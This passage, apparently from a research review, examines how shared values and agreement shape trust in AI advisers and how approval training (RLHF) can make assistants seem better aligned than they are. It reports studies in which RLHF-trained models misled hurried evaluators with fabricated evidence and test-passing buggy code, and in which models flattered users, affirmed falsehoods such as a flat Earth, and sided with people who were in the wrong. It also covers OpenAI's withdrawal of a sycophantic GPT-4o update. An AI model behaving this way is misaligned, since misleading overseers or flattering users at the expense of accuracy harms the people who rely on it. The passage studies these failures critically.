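But the attempt to control similarity had failed. Participants rated agents B and C as more similar than agent A, which was meant to be the most similar. Mehrotra and colleagues looked at the participants who had found B more similar than A. These people often ranked self-direction and universalism highest, which have little bearing on a hostage rescue. They often ranked security and stimulation, which bear on it directly, third or fourth. The questionnaire had measured what people valued in general, while the theory concerns the values that are salient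 in the situation. Participants may also have read values into the advice that the researchers didn't mean to express. The researchers had needed three rounds of revision to settle the wording.

Without that control, the experiment is weak evidence about cause. It found a correlation between two ratings that the same person gave to the same advice within minutes. Someone who found the advice sensible had reason to rate it highly on both, and Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that such consistency could explain the correlation. They also pooled 436 ratings from 89 people, so participants who rated every agent generously would have strengthened the correlation whatever the agents recommended. Of the 55 who explained their choice of agent, 42 per cent gave reasons related to shared values. Another 23 per cent cited balanced advice, which most people would want in a hostage rescue whatever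 their values.

A developer matching an assistant to a user's general profile would face the same difficulty. The academic's profile might well have ranked consistency near the top, but the student's email was about something else.

### Whether agreement causes trust

Opinions are easier to control in an experiment than values. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, asked a representative sample of 1,000 people in Britain for their views on one of five topics, such as space exploration or higher taxes for the rich. Each person then discussed the topic for three to five minutes with a version of OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the motion and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert.

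This design avoids the problem that undermined the hostage study. Supporters and critics of space exploration each gave higher ratings to the model that argued their side. If the case for exploration had simply been better, both groups would have rated the model that made it more highly. Because each person was assigned a model at random, agreement must have caused the difference in ratings.

Participants trusted a model modestly more when it agreed with them. When agreement rose by one standard deviation, trust rose by about 0.22 standard deviations and rated competence by 0.19. Participants also found a model that agreed with them warmer and more persuasive. Matching personality didn't help. When the match rose by one standard deviation, trust changed by −0.07 standard deviations and rated competence by −0.06. Participants of every personality rated the extroverted model about equally,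 but introverts trusted the introverted model less than extroverts did. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may have found it harder to keep a conversation going with a model that didn't take the lead.

People can share an opinion without sharing a value, since they can want higher taxes on the rich for different reasons. The experiment also leaves open what kind of trust grew. Agreement raised ratings of competence almost as much as ratings of trust, as the theory of social trust and confidence would predict. A simpler explanation is that people think their own opinions are correct, so they think a chatbot that reaches the same conclusion got the answer right. Neither explanation requires participants to have thought about the model's goals.

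Li and Xu (2025) tested whether similar values matter as much with an AI as with a person in *Differences in Value Alignment Effects Between Human-AI Interaction and Interpersonal Interaction*. In their first experiment, 145 young adults read statements on social issues from two partners, one conservative and one more open, and said whose views were closer to their own. Both partners were AI systems for about half the participants and human for the rest. Participants then imagined dilemmas in finance, healthcare and human resources, rated how willing they would be to ask each partner for advice, and chose whose advice they would adopt.

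Participants preferred the like-minded partner whether the partners were AI systems or people. For seeking advice, the average preference was 0.79 standard deviations above zero in both groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 79 per cent of participants preferred to ask the partner who shared their views. For adopting advice, the average was 0.85 with AI partners and 0.92 with human ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Individual answers varied a good deal between dilemmas, although Li and Xu found the same general pattern in all three areas.

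The second experiment, with 116 participants, controlled similarity directly. Participants filled in a values questionnaire, then saw charts comparing their own profile with those of two partners, one similar and one dissimilar. They then faced dilemmas, some of which called for a judgement of fact and others for a judgement of value. They preferred the similar partner more strongly than participants had in the first experiment. For seeking advice, the preference was 0.92 with AI partners and 1.00 with human ones, and for adopting advice it was about 1.6 with both. Similarity mattered less with an AI than with a person on questions of value, but there was no clear difference on questions of fact. The evidence for this contrast between value and fact questions was fairly strong for adopting advice and borderline for seeking it.

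Li and Xu treat the contrast as a warning that people are less vigilant about an AI's values than about a person's in decisions where values matter. But they explain it by suggesting that questions of value remind people that an AI has no genuine values. Someone who believes this has little reason to take much notice of a chart of its values, so the lower vigilance may reflect scepticism more than carelessness.

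Averaged over AI and human partners, shared values mattered about as much on questions of fact as on questions of value. This is perhaps more worrying, because people preferred to ask the partner who shared their values even about the facts of a financial problem, where a partner's views on tradition or achievement are no obvious guide to whether it can get the answer right.

These effects are far larger than those Eder and colleagues found, probably mostly because the studies were designed differently. Li and Xu's participants knew almost nothing about the two partners except which one resembled them. They imagined the dilemmas, received no advice, and may have guessed what the researchers expected. In the hostage study, perceived similarity explained 31 per cent of the variation in trust, partly because the same people supplied both ratings. Eder and colleagues' participants had a whole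 conversation to judge, and agreement explained only about 5 per cent of the variation, which is the best available guide to a short exchange with a real chatbot. Agreement does cause people to say they trust an AI more, but other qualities could easily outweigh it.

### Following an AI that disagrees

None of those ratings shows what people do with an AI's advice. Eder and colleagues came closer by measuring participants' opinions again after the chat. People thought the model more persuasive when it agreed with them, but they changed their opinions more when it did not. Some of this difference would have happened anyway, because people whose first answers are unusually strong tend to give milder ones the second time, which can look like persuasion by the other side. A model that already agrees with someone also has less room to change their opinion. Even so, participants' trust in the model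 was a poor guide to how much it had influenced them.

Narayanan, Yu and colleagues found a similar split in *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?* (2023), a randomised experiment on who should receive a donated kidney. Participants made decisions with no AI recommendations, with recommendations from an AI whose values resembled theirs, or with recommendations from one whose values did not. The dissimilar AI had more effect on decisions overall, but when participants disagreed with the AI, they were more likely to defer to it if its values were similar to theirs.

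People can be more willing to defer to an AI that shares their values and still change fewer decisions because of it, since such an AI seldom disagrees with them. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, if the similar AI disagrees with a person in 10 and the person defers to it in 40 per cent of those, it changes four decisions. If a dissimilar AI disagrees in 50 cases and the person defers in only 20 per cent of those, it changes ten. Counting changed decisions would therefore suggest that people relied more on the dissimilar AI.

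Narayanan and colleagues also found that the effect came from the similar values the AI displayed through its recommendations, not from participants perceiving the AI as similar. This fits poorly with the theory of salient value similarity, in which people trust those who *seem* to share their values. Perhaps participants came to respect a run of sensible recommendations without forming any view about the AI's values. The disagreements may also have been easier to give way on, because an AI with nearly the same priorities as a person will disagree with them mainly over close calls, such as two patients with almost equal claims. If so, the higher rate of giving way is weak evidence of trust.

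### Why alignment matters more when danger is common

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, present a model for calculating how values affect trust. A person searches a series of buildings, some of which contain a threat. Before each search, a robot adviser recommends either using an armoured robot for protection, which is safe but slow, or going in without it. "Values" here means how much weight the person and the adviser each put on saving health and on saving time, a narrower definition than in the other studies. Each party's two weights add up to 1.

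Going in unprotected costs 10 times the weight on health if there is a threat, and nothing if the building is empty. Using the armoured robot always costs 10 times the weight on time. After each building, the person uses their own weights to compare the recommended action with the alternative. Let *P* be 1 if the recommended action was at least as good, and 0 if it was worse. The model keeps two running totals:

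*α*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ₋₁ + *s* · *P*ᵢ

*β*ᵢ = *β*ᵢ₋₁ + *f* · (1 − *P*ᵢ)

The numbers *s* and *f* measure how strongly this person reacts to a success and to a failure. Trust at building *i* follows a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has an average of *α*/(*α* + *β*). If *α* is 6, *β* is 4, *s* is 1 and *f* is 2, average trust is 0.60. One good recommendation raises it to 7/11, or about 0.64, and one bad recommendation lowers it to 6/12, or 0.50.

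Suppose a cautious person gives health a weight of 0.8, while the adviser weighs health and time equally. By the adviser's weights, using the armoured robot means a certain loss of 5, while going without it means a loss of 5 only if there is a threat. An adviser that considers one building at a time will therefore always recommend going without. This suits the cautious person if the building is empty. If there is a threat, following the recommendation means a loss of 8 by that person's weights, compared with 2 for using the robot.

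The advice therefore fails exactly as often as threats occur. With the reactions in the example above, average trust would move towards about 0.54 if 30 per cent of the buildings held threats, and towards about 0.18 if 70 per cent did. Bhat and colleagues ran simulations using reaction rates estimated from people in an earlier study, and their misaligned advisers also kept fairly high trust when threats were rare and lost it when threats were common.

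"High risk" in this study means that threats are frequent, though individually no more serious. Frequency matters because the two sets of priorities lead to different results only when there is a threat behind the door. The academic's routine mail was a low-risk task in this sense.

In the simulations, an adviser could also lose the person's trust despite sharing their values exactly. If both care about almost nothing except health, the adviser will recommend the armoured robot nearly everywhere. When threats are rare, most buildings contain none, and the person, who judges by results, keeps finding that the time was wasted. The advice is then counted as a failure under the formula, even though it was right given what anyone could have known beforehand.

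The formula assumes that advice that suits a person's priorities raises their trust, so none of this is yet evidence about people. An experiment tested the assumption with 24 students at the University of Michigan, who played the mission on a computer. They searched 40 buildings, 23 of which contained threats, and reported their trust after each building. Each student played three times, each time with a different version of the adviser. One version had fixed priorities. Another worked out the student's priorities from their choices and used them to predict the student's behaviour, but still based its recommendations on its own priorities. The adaptive version worked out the student's priorities and adopted them.

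| | Fixed priorities | Learned but did not adopt | Learned and adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust after the last building | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Choices that matched the advice (of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on it (7-point scale) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Performance score | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Students trusted the adaptive adviser more than the others, by about one standard deviation on average. Learning a student's priorities without adopting them made almost no difference. As in the kidney experiment, trust depended on the recommendations. Students also reported a lower workload with the adaptive adviser and felt they performed better, but the difference in their actual performance was not statistically significant.

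The third row of the table is probably not a good measure of reliance. Bhat and colleagues think that the students made much the same choices whichever adviser they had, because the screen usually gave them enough information to decide for themselves. The adaptive adviser's recommendations matched those choices more often. The researchers' own model of behaviour allows for this, because the chance that a person's choice matches the advice is *t* + (1 − *t*)*p*, where *t* is their trust and *p* is the chance that they would have chosen that action anyway. If *p* is 0.7, a person with no trust will still match the advice 70 per cent of the time. So the study gives good evidence that serving people's priorities raises their trust in an adviser, but much weaker evidence that it makes them defer to the adviser's judgement.

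The study was also small, and all its participants were students at one university. They faced only the high level of threat, so the claim that alignment matters less at low risk rests on the simulations. The benefit also depended on the other two advisers having priorities that suited the students poorly. An adviser with a good initial guess would have gained less by adapting.

### Choosing an adviser and letting it act

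The students kept the final decision throughout. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked what happens when an adviser might take over that decision. They also distinguished recommending what the user's values favour from giving reasons the user cares about, two kinds of similarity that other experiments had treated as one.

The researchers measured the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas that each set one value against another. In one, the user can go to a friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare a presentation for work. If a participant ranked benevolence above achievement, the researchers treated going to the party as the decision that person's values favoured. Three AI advisers then replied:

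- The fully aligned adviser recommended the party, because being there shows care for the friend.
- The decision-aligned adviser recommended the party, because going shows competence and strengthens the user's reputation.
- The reason-aligned adviser recommended staying at home, because caring for the friend also means keeping up the friendship without overextending oneself.

Participants knew the advisers only by their colours, and each adviser kept to its pattern across all eight dilemmas. When asked which one they would consult about a similar decision, 40 per cent of the time participants chose the reason-aligned adviser, 31 per cent the fully aligned one and 29 per cent the decision-aligned one. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advice that offers an alternative, as long as it appeals to what they care about.

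The figures also fit the possibility that participants ignored the advisers' reasons and chose by recommendation alone. Two of the three advisers always recommended the same option, so participants who liked that option had two advisers to choose from, while those who liked the other had one. Suppose participants liked the option their measured values favoured 60 per cent of the time and split evenly between the two advisers that recommended it. The shares would then be 30, 30 and 40 per cent, almost exactly what Park and colleagues found. Only the choice between the fully aligned and decision-aligned advisers tests the reasons with the recommendation held fixed, and participants showed no reliable preference there. A fourth adviser, recommending the other option for the other reasons, would have helped to show whether the reasons mattered.

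Participants may well have often liked the option that their values supposedly opposed. Park and colleagues inferred the favoured decision from a general questionnaire, and they acknowledge that a participant might not make that decision. For example, a person can rank benevolence above achievement and still think that the presentation matters more this week. Mehrotra and colleagues had the same problem with their hostage scenario.

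Participants then considered six new tasks, including answering an apology, dividing a charity donation and screening job candidates, this time without seeing what the advisers would recommend. For each task, they said which adviser, if any, they would consult and which, if any, they would allow to act for them. The reason-aligned adviser lost its lead. Among people who chose an adviser, the balance moved 12.9 percentage points towards the fully aligned one, although no adviser was reliably ahead. This is roughly what one would expect if participants had earlier preferred particular recommendations, which they could no longer see.

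Participants declined every adviser in 12 per cent of cases when choosing whom to consult, and in 38 per cent when choosing whom to let act. The tasks were the same, so the adviser's role must account for the difference. In a separate set of situations, participants turned down an adviser's help drafting a reply to a friend 27 per cent of the time, even though they could have edited the draft before sending it.

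One of the advisers offered matched the participant's measured values in both its decisions and its reasons, but many participants still would not let it act. Their refusal does not necessarily mean they trusted it less. Someone who consults an adviser can ignore bad advice, so a mistake does little harm. An adviser that acts can do damage before anyone checks, which raises *L*, the loss from bad behaviour, and therefore raises the level of trust that delegation requires. A person can trust an adviser enough to ask for its advice but not enough to let it act. Participants may also have refused for reasons unrelated to the adviser's values, such as thinking that people should answer an apology themselves. Their answers had no real consequences, so the true rate of refusal could be quite different.

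People with the clearest priorities were the most likely to refuse an adviser. Park and colleagues measured how far apart each person's scores on the competing values were, and compared the third of participants with the smallest gaps to the third with the largest. Refusals rose from 5 per cent in the first group to 17 per cent in the second for consulting, and from 16 to 41 per cent for drafting. Refusals to let an adviser act were common in every group, and their link with clear priorities was not statistically reliable. This analysis was exploratory, but if shared values increase trust, one would expect people with clear priorities to refuse less often, because their values should be the easiest for an adviser to match.

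## How training for approval makes systems seem aligned

In those experiments, researchers chose which values each adviser would display. A commercial assistant acquires much of its manner and many of its priorities in training, which partly rewards it for answers that people like. People like answers for both good and bad reasons, so this training can improve both an assistant's actual alignment and its apparent alignment, though not necessarily at the same rate.

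### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers usually train models for approval with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a language model that can predict text and train it to imitate good answers. The model then writes two or more answers to the same request, and a human rater picks the best one.

Asking people to judge every answer the model writes during training would cost too much. The developer therefore uses the raters' choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the common Bradley-Terry version, scores of *r*₁ and *r*₂ for two answers mean that a rater will choose the first with probability

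1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. A lead of one point makes it 73 per cent and a lead of two points 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices.

Finally, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of this step, in which training multiplies the original probability of each answer by *e*^(*βr*) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here *r* is the answer's score and *β* is how strongly training favours high scores. If *β* is 1 and one answer scores two points more than another, training multiplies the odds of getting the higher-scoring answer rather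 than the other by about 7.4.

Training for approval can reward the appearance of alignment because raters can judge only what they see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of reward. The true reward reflects what the developer wants, such as a program that works, and judging it often takes experts with unlimited time. The human reward is the judgment of an ordinary rater in a hurry, who may miss subtle errors and approve an answer because it is long, assertive or flattering. The training reward is a reward model's imitation of that judgment, which the developer trains on in the hope of improving the true reward.

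A rater comparing two replies to the student who wanted a thesis extension could see which was more courteous and better argued, but not how this academic weighs a family emergency against a rule.

Users judge the finished assistant by much the same signs that earned approval in training. A considerate, well-reasoned reply is normally some evidence of good priorities, but weaker evidence once a developer has trained the assistant to produce such replies. Wen and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less accurate when people target it.

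### How appearance outruns alignment

An example with invented numbers shows how far perceived and actual alignment can diverge. Suppose an assistant writes ten answers to a request and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the sum of the answer's true alignment, meaning how well it serves the user by the user's own standard, and how pleasing its manner is. These two qualities vary independently from answer to answer, each following a bell curve.

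The selected answer will probably be above average in both alignment and manner. Alignment's share of the expected excess score is its variance divided by the total variance. That share is half if alignment and manner have equal variances, and one fifth if manner has four times the variance of alignment. The table gives the expected gains over an average answer, in standard deviations of alignment.

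| Variance of manner (alignment has 1) | Gain in alignment | Gain in manner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 2.75 |

In the last row, the selected answer seems 3.44 better than average but is actually 0.69 better. Anyone who took the score at face value would overestimate the improvement fivefold. The answer is still better than average, so the gap between apparent and actual alignment has grown without actual alignment falling.

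For alignment to fall, it has to conflict with whatever raises the score. Shapira and colleagues prove this for any quality *q* that an answer might have. When a developer keeps the best of *N* answers, the average of *q* changes by

*N* · Cov(*q*, *U*^(*N*−1)),

where *U* is the proportion of the model's answers that score no higher than this one. The covariance is negative when answers with more of the quality tend to rank lower, and only then does the quality decline. They prove a similar result for full training.

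In the illustration, a mild conflict between alignment and manner isn't enough for selection to lower alignment, because alignment also contributes to the score. With equal variances, selection can't lower alignment however strongly the two conflict. If manner has four times the variance of alignment, selection lowers alignment once the correlation between them drops below −0.5. At −0.8, choosing the best of ten answers lowers alignment by 0.69, the same amount it rose when the two were independent. Manner still improves by 2.75, so the selected answer looks better than average but is less aligned.

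### Convincing wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF can raise people's approval without making answers more correct. One small language model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Another wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers and ten student programmers judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the programmers had ten minutes for each program.

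After training, approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs. Correctness barely changed, and wrong outputs became harder to catch. Where the model was wrong both before and after training, the programmers accepted 48 per cent of its programs afterwards, up from 30 per cent, and the readers accepted 65 or 70 per cent of its answers, up from 41 or 47 per cent. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. They also wrote tangled programs that passed the few simple tests people tended to try.

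The study used models from 2023 and early 2024. It also had a more basic flaw in its code, which cut the passages very short, as Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages and estimated that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passages. The model being trained therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

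Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three set-ups with full passages, a newer model and instructions to reason in steps. With these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but they did not see the original pattern of reward rising as accuracy fell. The shortened passages therefore explain most of the missing improvement, but perhaps not all of the original result. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the programming task, where the software had also cut short about a third of the problems.

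In terms of the selection example, the original reward model scored manner and almost no alignment. The study is still good evidence that hurried people accept fluent wrong answers from a model trained this way, but much weaker evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has already happened in deployed products, where the feedback came from users rather than paid raters.

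### Agreeing with users who are wrong

A pleasing manner conflicts most with alignment when a user is mistaken, because agreement would please the user but a correction would help them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models encourage AI systems to agree with users' mistakes. They took factual questions and either added a user's mistaken belief or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions.

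The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on questions where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell on the others. The model was also more sycophantic overall after full RLHF than before it. In their mathematical analysis, training has little agreement to amplify if the model almost always corrects false beliefs to begin with.

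Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might reward agreement. Raters may find a supportive answer kinder, even when they know the user is wrong, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the request also rates the answer, since people who hold a false belief tend to approve of answers that confirm it. They have not tested this, but users rate answers to their own requests whenever they click the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply.

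Raters' dislike of blatant flattery only partly protects against training a model to flatter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of a model's answers are honest and equally good, and the other half is split evenly among ten flattering answers. Raters prefer each of nine flattering answers to an honest one 60 per cent of the time, because it is slightly more pleasant. The tenth is blatant, and they prefer it only 1 per cent of the time. In Bradley-Terry scores, the nine are each about 0.4 points above the honest answers and the tenth is about 4.6 points below, so flattery scores slightly worse on average. Yet with *β* at 1, training raises the flattering share from 50 to about 57 per cent, because the increase in mild flattery outweighs the near disappearance of the blatant answer.

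### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

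The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

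Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its usual tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users also tried the update and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions on the night of the 27th and began restoring the old version on the 28th.

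The update did better in users' ratings but moved further from OpenAI's published rules for its models, which discourage sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. OpenAI's explanation is plausible and fits the theory well, but the company gave no measurements that would let outsiders check how much each change contributed.

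### How flattery affects trust

The users who liked the update may not have trusted it more. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured trust directly in three experiments with 2,405 American participants. A preprint in October 2025 included two of the experiments, and *Science* published the full paper in March 2026.

The researchers first tested how sycophantic 11 existing models were, using requests for personal advice, statements about harmful actions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. In every selected post, the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of cases on average. On general advice, the models endorsed the user's actions far more often than human advisers, who did so 39 per cent of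 the time. These figures exclude replies that took no explicit side, which made up most of a typical model's replies to the advice questions, but the pattern was the same when the researchers counted those replies in other ways.

In the paper's headline figure, AI affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. This appears to be a difference in percentage points, since the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero. The tests ran between March and August 2025, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint. The models included GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose successors may behave differently.

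In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In one, with 804 people, the researchers also made the tone either warm or machine-like. In the other, with 801 people, they told some participants that a human had written the reply. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed it to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite.

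| Effect of the approving reply, compared with the disapproving one | Imagined dispute (tone varied) | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
| Performance trust (is capable, dependable) | +6% | +8% |
| Moral trust (is truthful, has integrity) | +6% | +9% |
| Intention to use the AI again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |

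Participants thus trusted the flattering model's ability and integrity more, much as people in the opinion-agreement experiment had found an agreeable chatbot more competent. Trust rose by only about half a point on a scale from 0 to 7. The replies had a larger effect on how people viewed the dispute. When they wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an approving one.

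Participants trusted the advice less when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but its approval affected their view of the dispute about as much as when they believed a human had written it. They also did not recognise the flattery, and called the flattering model objective, fair or unbiased about as often as they did the disapproving one.

However, the experiments included no neutral adviser, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so part of the difference in trust may be trust that the disapproving model lost. An assistant that insists you behaved immorally, whatever you tell it, deserves little trust either. In the third experiment, the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts and nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. That experiment is still good evidence about trust, because the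 researchers had fixed both models' verdicts before the conversation began. Neither model's judgement was more responsive to the facts, yet people put more trust in the one that took their side.

### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that training a model to sound friendly can also change the substance of what it says. A warm style did not change how participants judged the dispute in Cheng and colleagues' experiment on tone, but that result does not show that a friendlier assistant is harmless.

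They define warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent, so warmth is a cue to benevolence and therefore to alignment. They took real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies to be warmer while trying to keep the same content. They then trained GPT-4o and four smaller open-weight models to imitate the rewritten replies. Because this training did not use RLHF, no rater's preference for agreement could have affected it.

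The warm models made more mistakes on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. Their error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than that of the original models, a relative increase of about 60 per cent. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. In one example, a user feels down and thinks that the Earth is flat. The original model's reply describes the Earth as a sphere, while the warm model's reply offers sympathy and affirms that the Earth is flat.

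Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on replies rewritten to be cold (direct, concise and unemotional), to check whether any retraining would have done the same damage. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but this explained little of the gap. All but the smallest warm model kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the gap was not simply due to a loss of ability. A developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

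Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn the trade-off between warmth and accuracy from people, who often soften hard truths to preserve a relationship. If so, the text that models learn from already contains the conflict that must exist for training in warmth to reduce alignment. The size of the effect in commercial assistants is less certain, because this experiment trained only for warmth, while commercial developers can also reward accuracy.

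### The case for approval training

Approval is a flawed but informative measure of alignment. Most people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one when they can tell the difference, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In the selection example, alignment rose whenever manner was independent of it. Chandna and colleagues obtained their 23-point gain in accuracy with a reward model trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. On most of the questions Shapira and colleagues tested, selecting for a high score made the model more likely to correct the user. Training for approval can therefore improve an assistant even if it also makes the assistant seem more aligned than it is.

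Developers can also train against sycophancy. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would change its training methods and its instructions to the model to steer the model away from flattery. It also promised to measure sycophancy in its release tests and to block a release over bad behaviour even when users' ratings were good. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. They cite earlier experiments in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy.

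Such a penalty should apply only when the user is wrong, because an assistant that contradicted everyone would be no better aligned. A developer can often establish who is right in medicine or arithmetic, but in a quarrel between two friends the developer has only one person's account and no correct answer to check it against. The penalty also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a neutral reply is hard to distinguish from one that implicitly accepts the user's version of events. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to flatter in ways the detector misses.

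Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces will solve the problem, since users prefer flattering models and return to them. The GPT-4o episode is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI withdrew a version that its test users had liked. But that version was so effusive that its flattery was hard to miss. Participants who described a flattering adviser as fair and objective would have had no reason to complain about it.

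## Comparing perceived with actual alignment

Training for approval can make an assistant seem better aligned than it is. To measure the gap, researchers need a rating from its users, a test in situations those users have not seen, and a standard for scoring the results. The rating is easy to collect now that Hegemann and colleagues have published a scale for it. The test needs new situations because a system that did well in the ones its users saw deserves a good rating for those. The standard is the hardest part because someone has to decide what the right answer would have been for each user.

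The rating and the test should also use the same unit, because researchers can't subtract a match rate of 70 per cent from a score of 4.1 out of 5. They could instead ask users for a forecast. If the academic expects the assistant to answer 19 of the next 20 emails acceptably, and it manages 15, the gap is 20 percentage points.

### Twelve people and their energy agents

A small study of household energy comes closest to such a comparison, although it did not ask for forecasts. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK to design AI agents that would answer questions about energy as those people would. Such agents might one day choose a tariff or decide when to charge the car, and many people would be glad to hand over these decisions.

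Participants first filled in a survey about their values, personality, attitudes and homes. GPT-5, running in Microsoft's Copilot, used each person's answers to write a description of them. In an online interview of about an hour, participants corrected the description and added to it. One, for example, wanted her agent to know that she would rather be cold and have beautiful windows. Participants then answered three hypothetical questions and compared their answers with the agent's. Where the two were very different, the participant's comments were added to the description and the agent answered the question again.

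Afterwards, participants completed a survey based on five new scenarios, including limits on charging electric cars and power cuts. The agents answered the same questions separately, and participants never saw how the answers compared. In that survey, ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent did a good job of representing their preferences, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed.

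In the new scenarios, some agents took the same side as their person on every question, while others did so on almost none. Only one disagreement was between strong support and strong opposition, but milder disagreements were common.

The agents also differed from the people in consistent ways. They resembled one another much more than the people did, and their answers to numerical questions clustered around the middle of the scale. They were more decisive, often expressing strong views and never choosing "neither", which people sometimes did. They also explained their answers more abstractly, writing about choice, transparency and "core values", while people mentioned a family member or a television programme.

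One scenario proposed slowing the charging of electric cars when little renewable power was available. Whenever a person and an agent took opposite sides, the agent supported the proposal and the person opposed it. The people who objected worried that they might need the car, perhaps urgently. The interviews had not covered electric cars, so the agents had no information about this worry, and their answers focused on the benefits to the grid.

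The agents matched people best on questions where the people agreed with one another. Suppose ten of the 12 people support a proposal and every agent supports it too. The agents then match 83 per cent of the people, but would have done as well without the descriptions. If the people are evenly split, the same agents match only half of them. A test of whether an agent represents a particular person therefore needs a baseline, such as the answers of an agent built from a stranger's description. Fell reports no such baseline for the new scenarios.

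### Why participants rated their agents so highly

Fell proposes several causes, which he calls an "overtrust engine" when they work together. One is that the testing was limited and usually ended well. He compares the risk to goal misgeneralisation, in which a system in a novel situation pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

A hypothetical example shows why matching answers at the end were weak evidence of alignment. Suppose a good agent would match its person on 90 per cent of questions and a poor one on 60 per cent. With one attempt at each of three questions, the good agent would match on all three 73 per cent of the time and the poor one 22 per cent, so three matches would be fair evidence of a good agent. But if each mismatch leads to a correction and another attempt, both agents will probably finish with three matches, and the person will learn almost nothing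 about which kind of agent they have.

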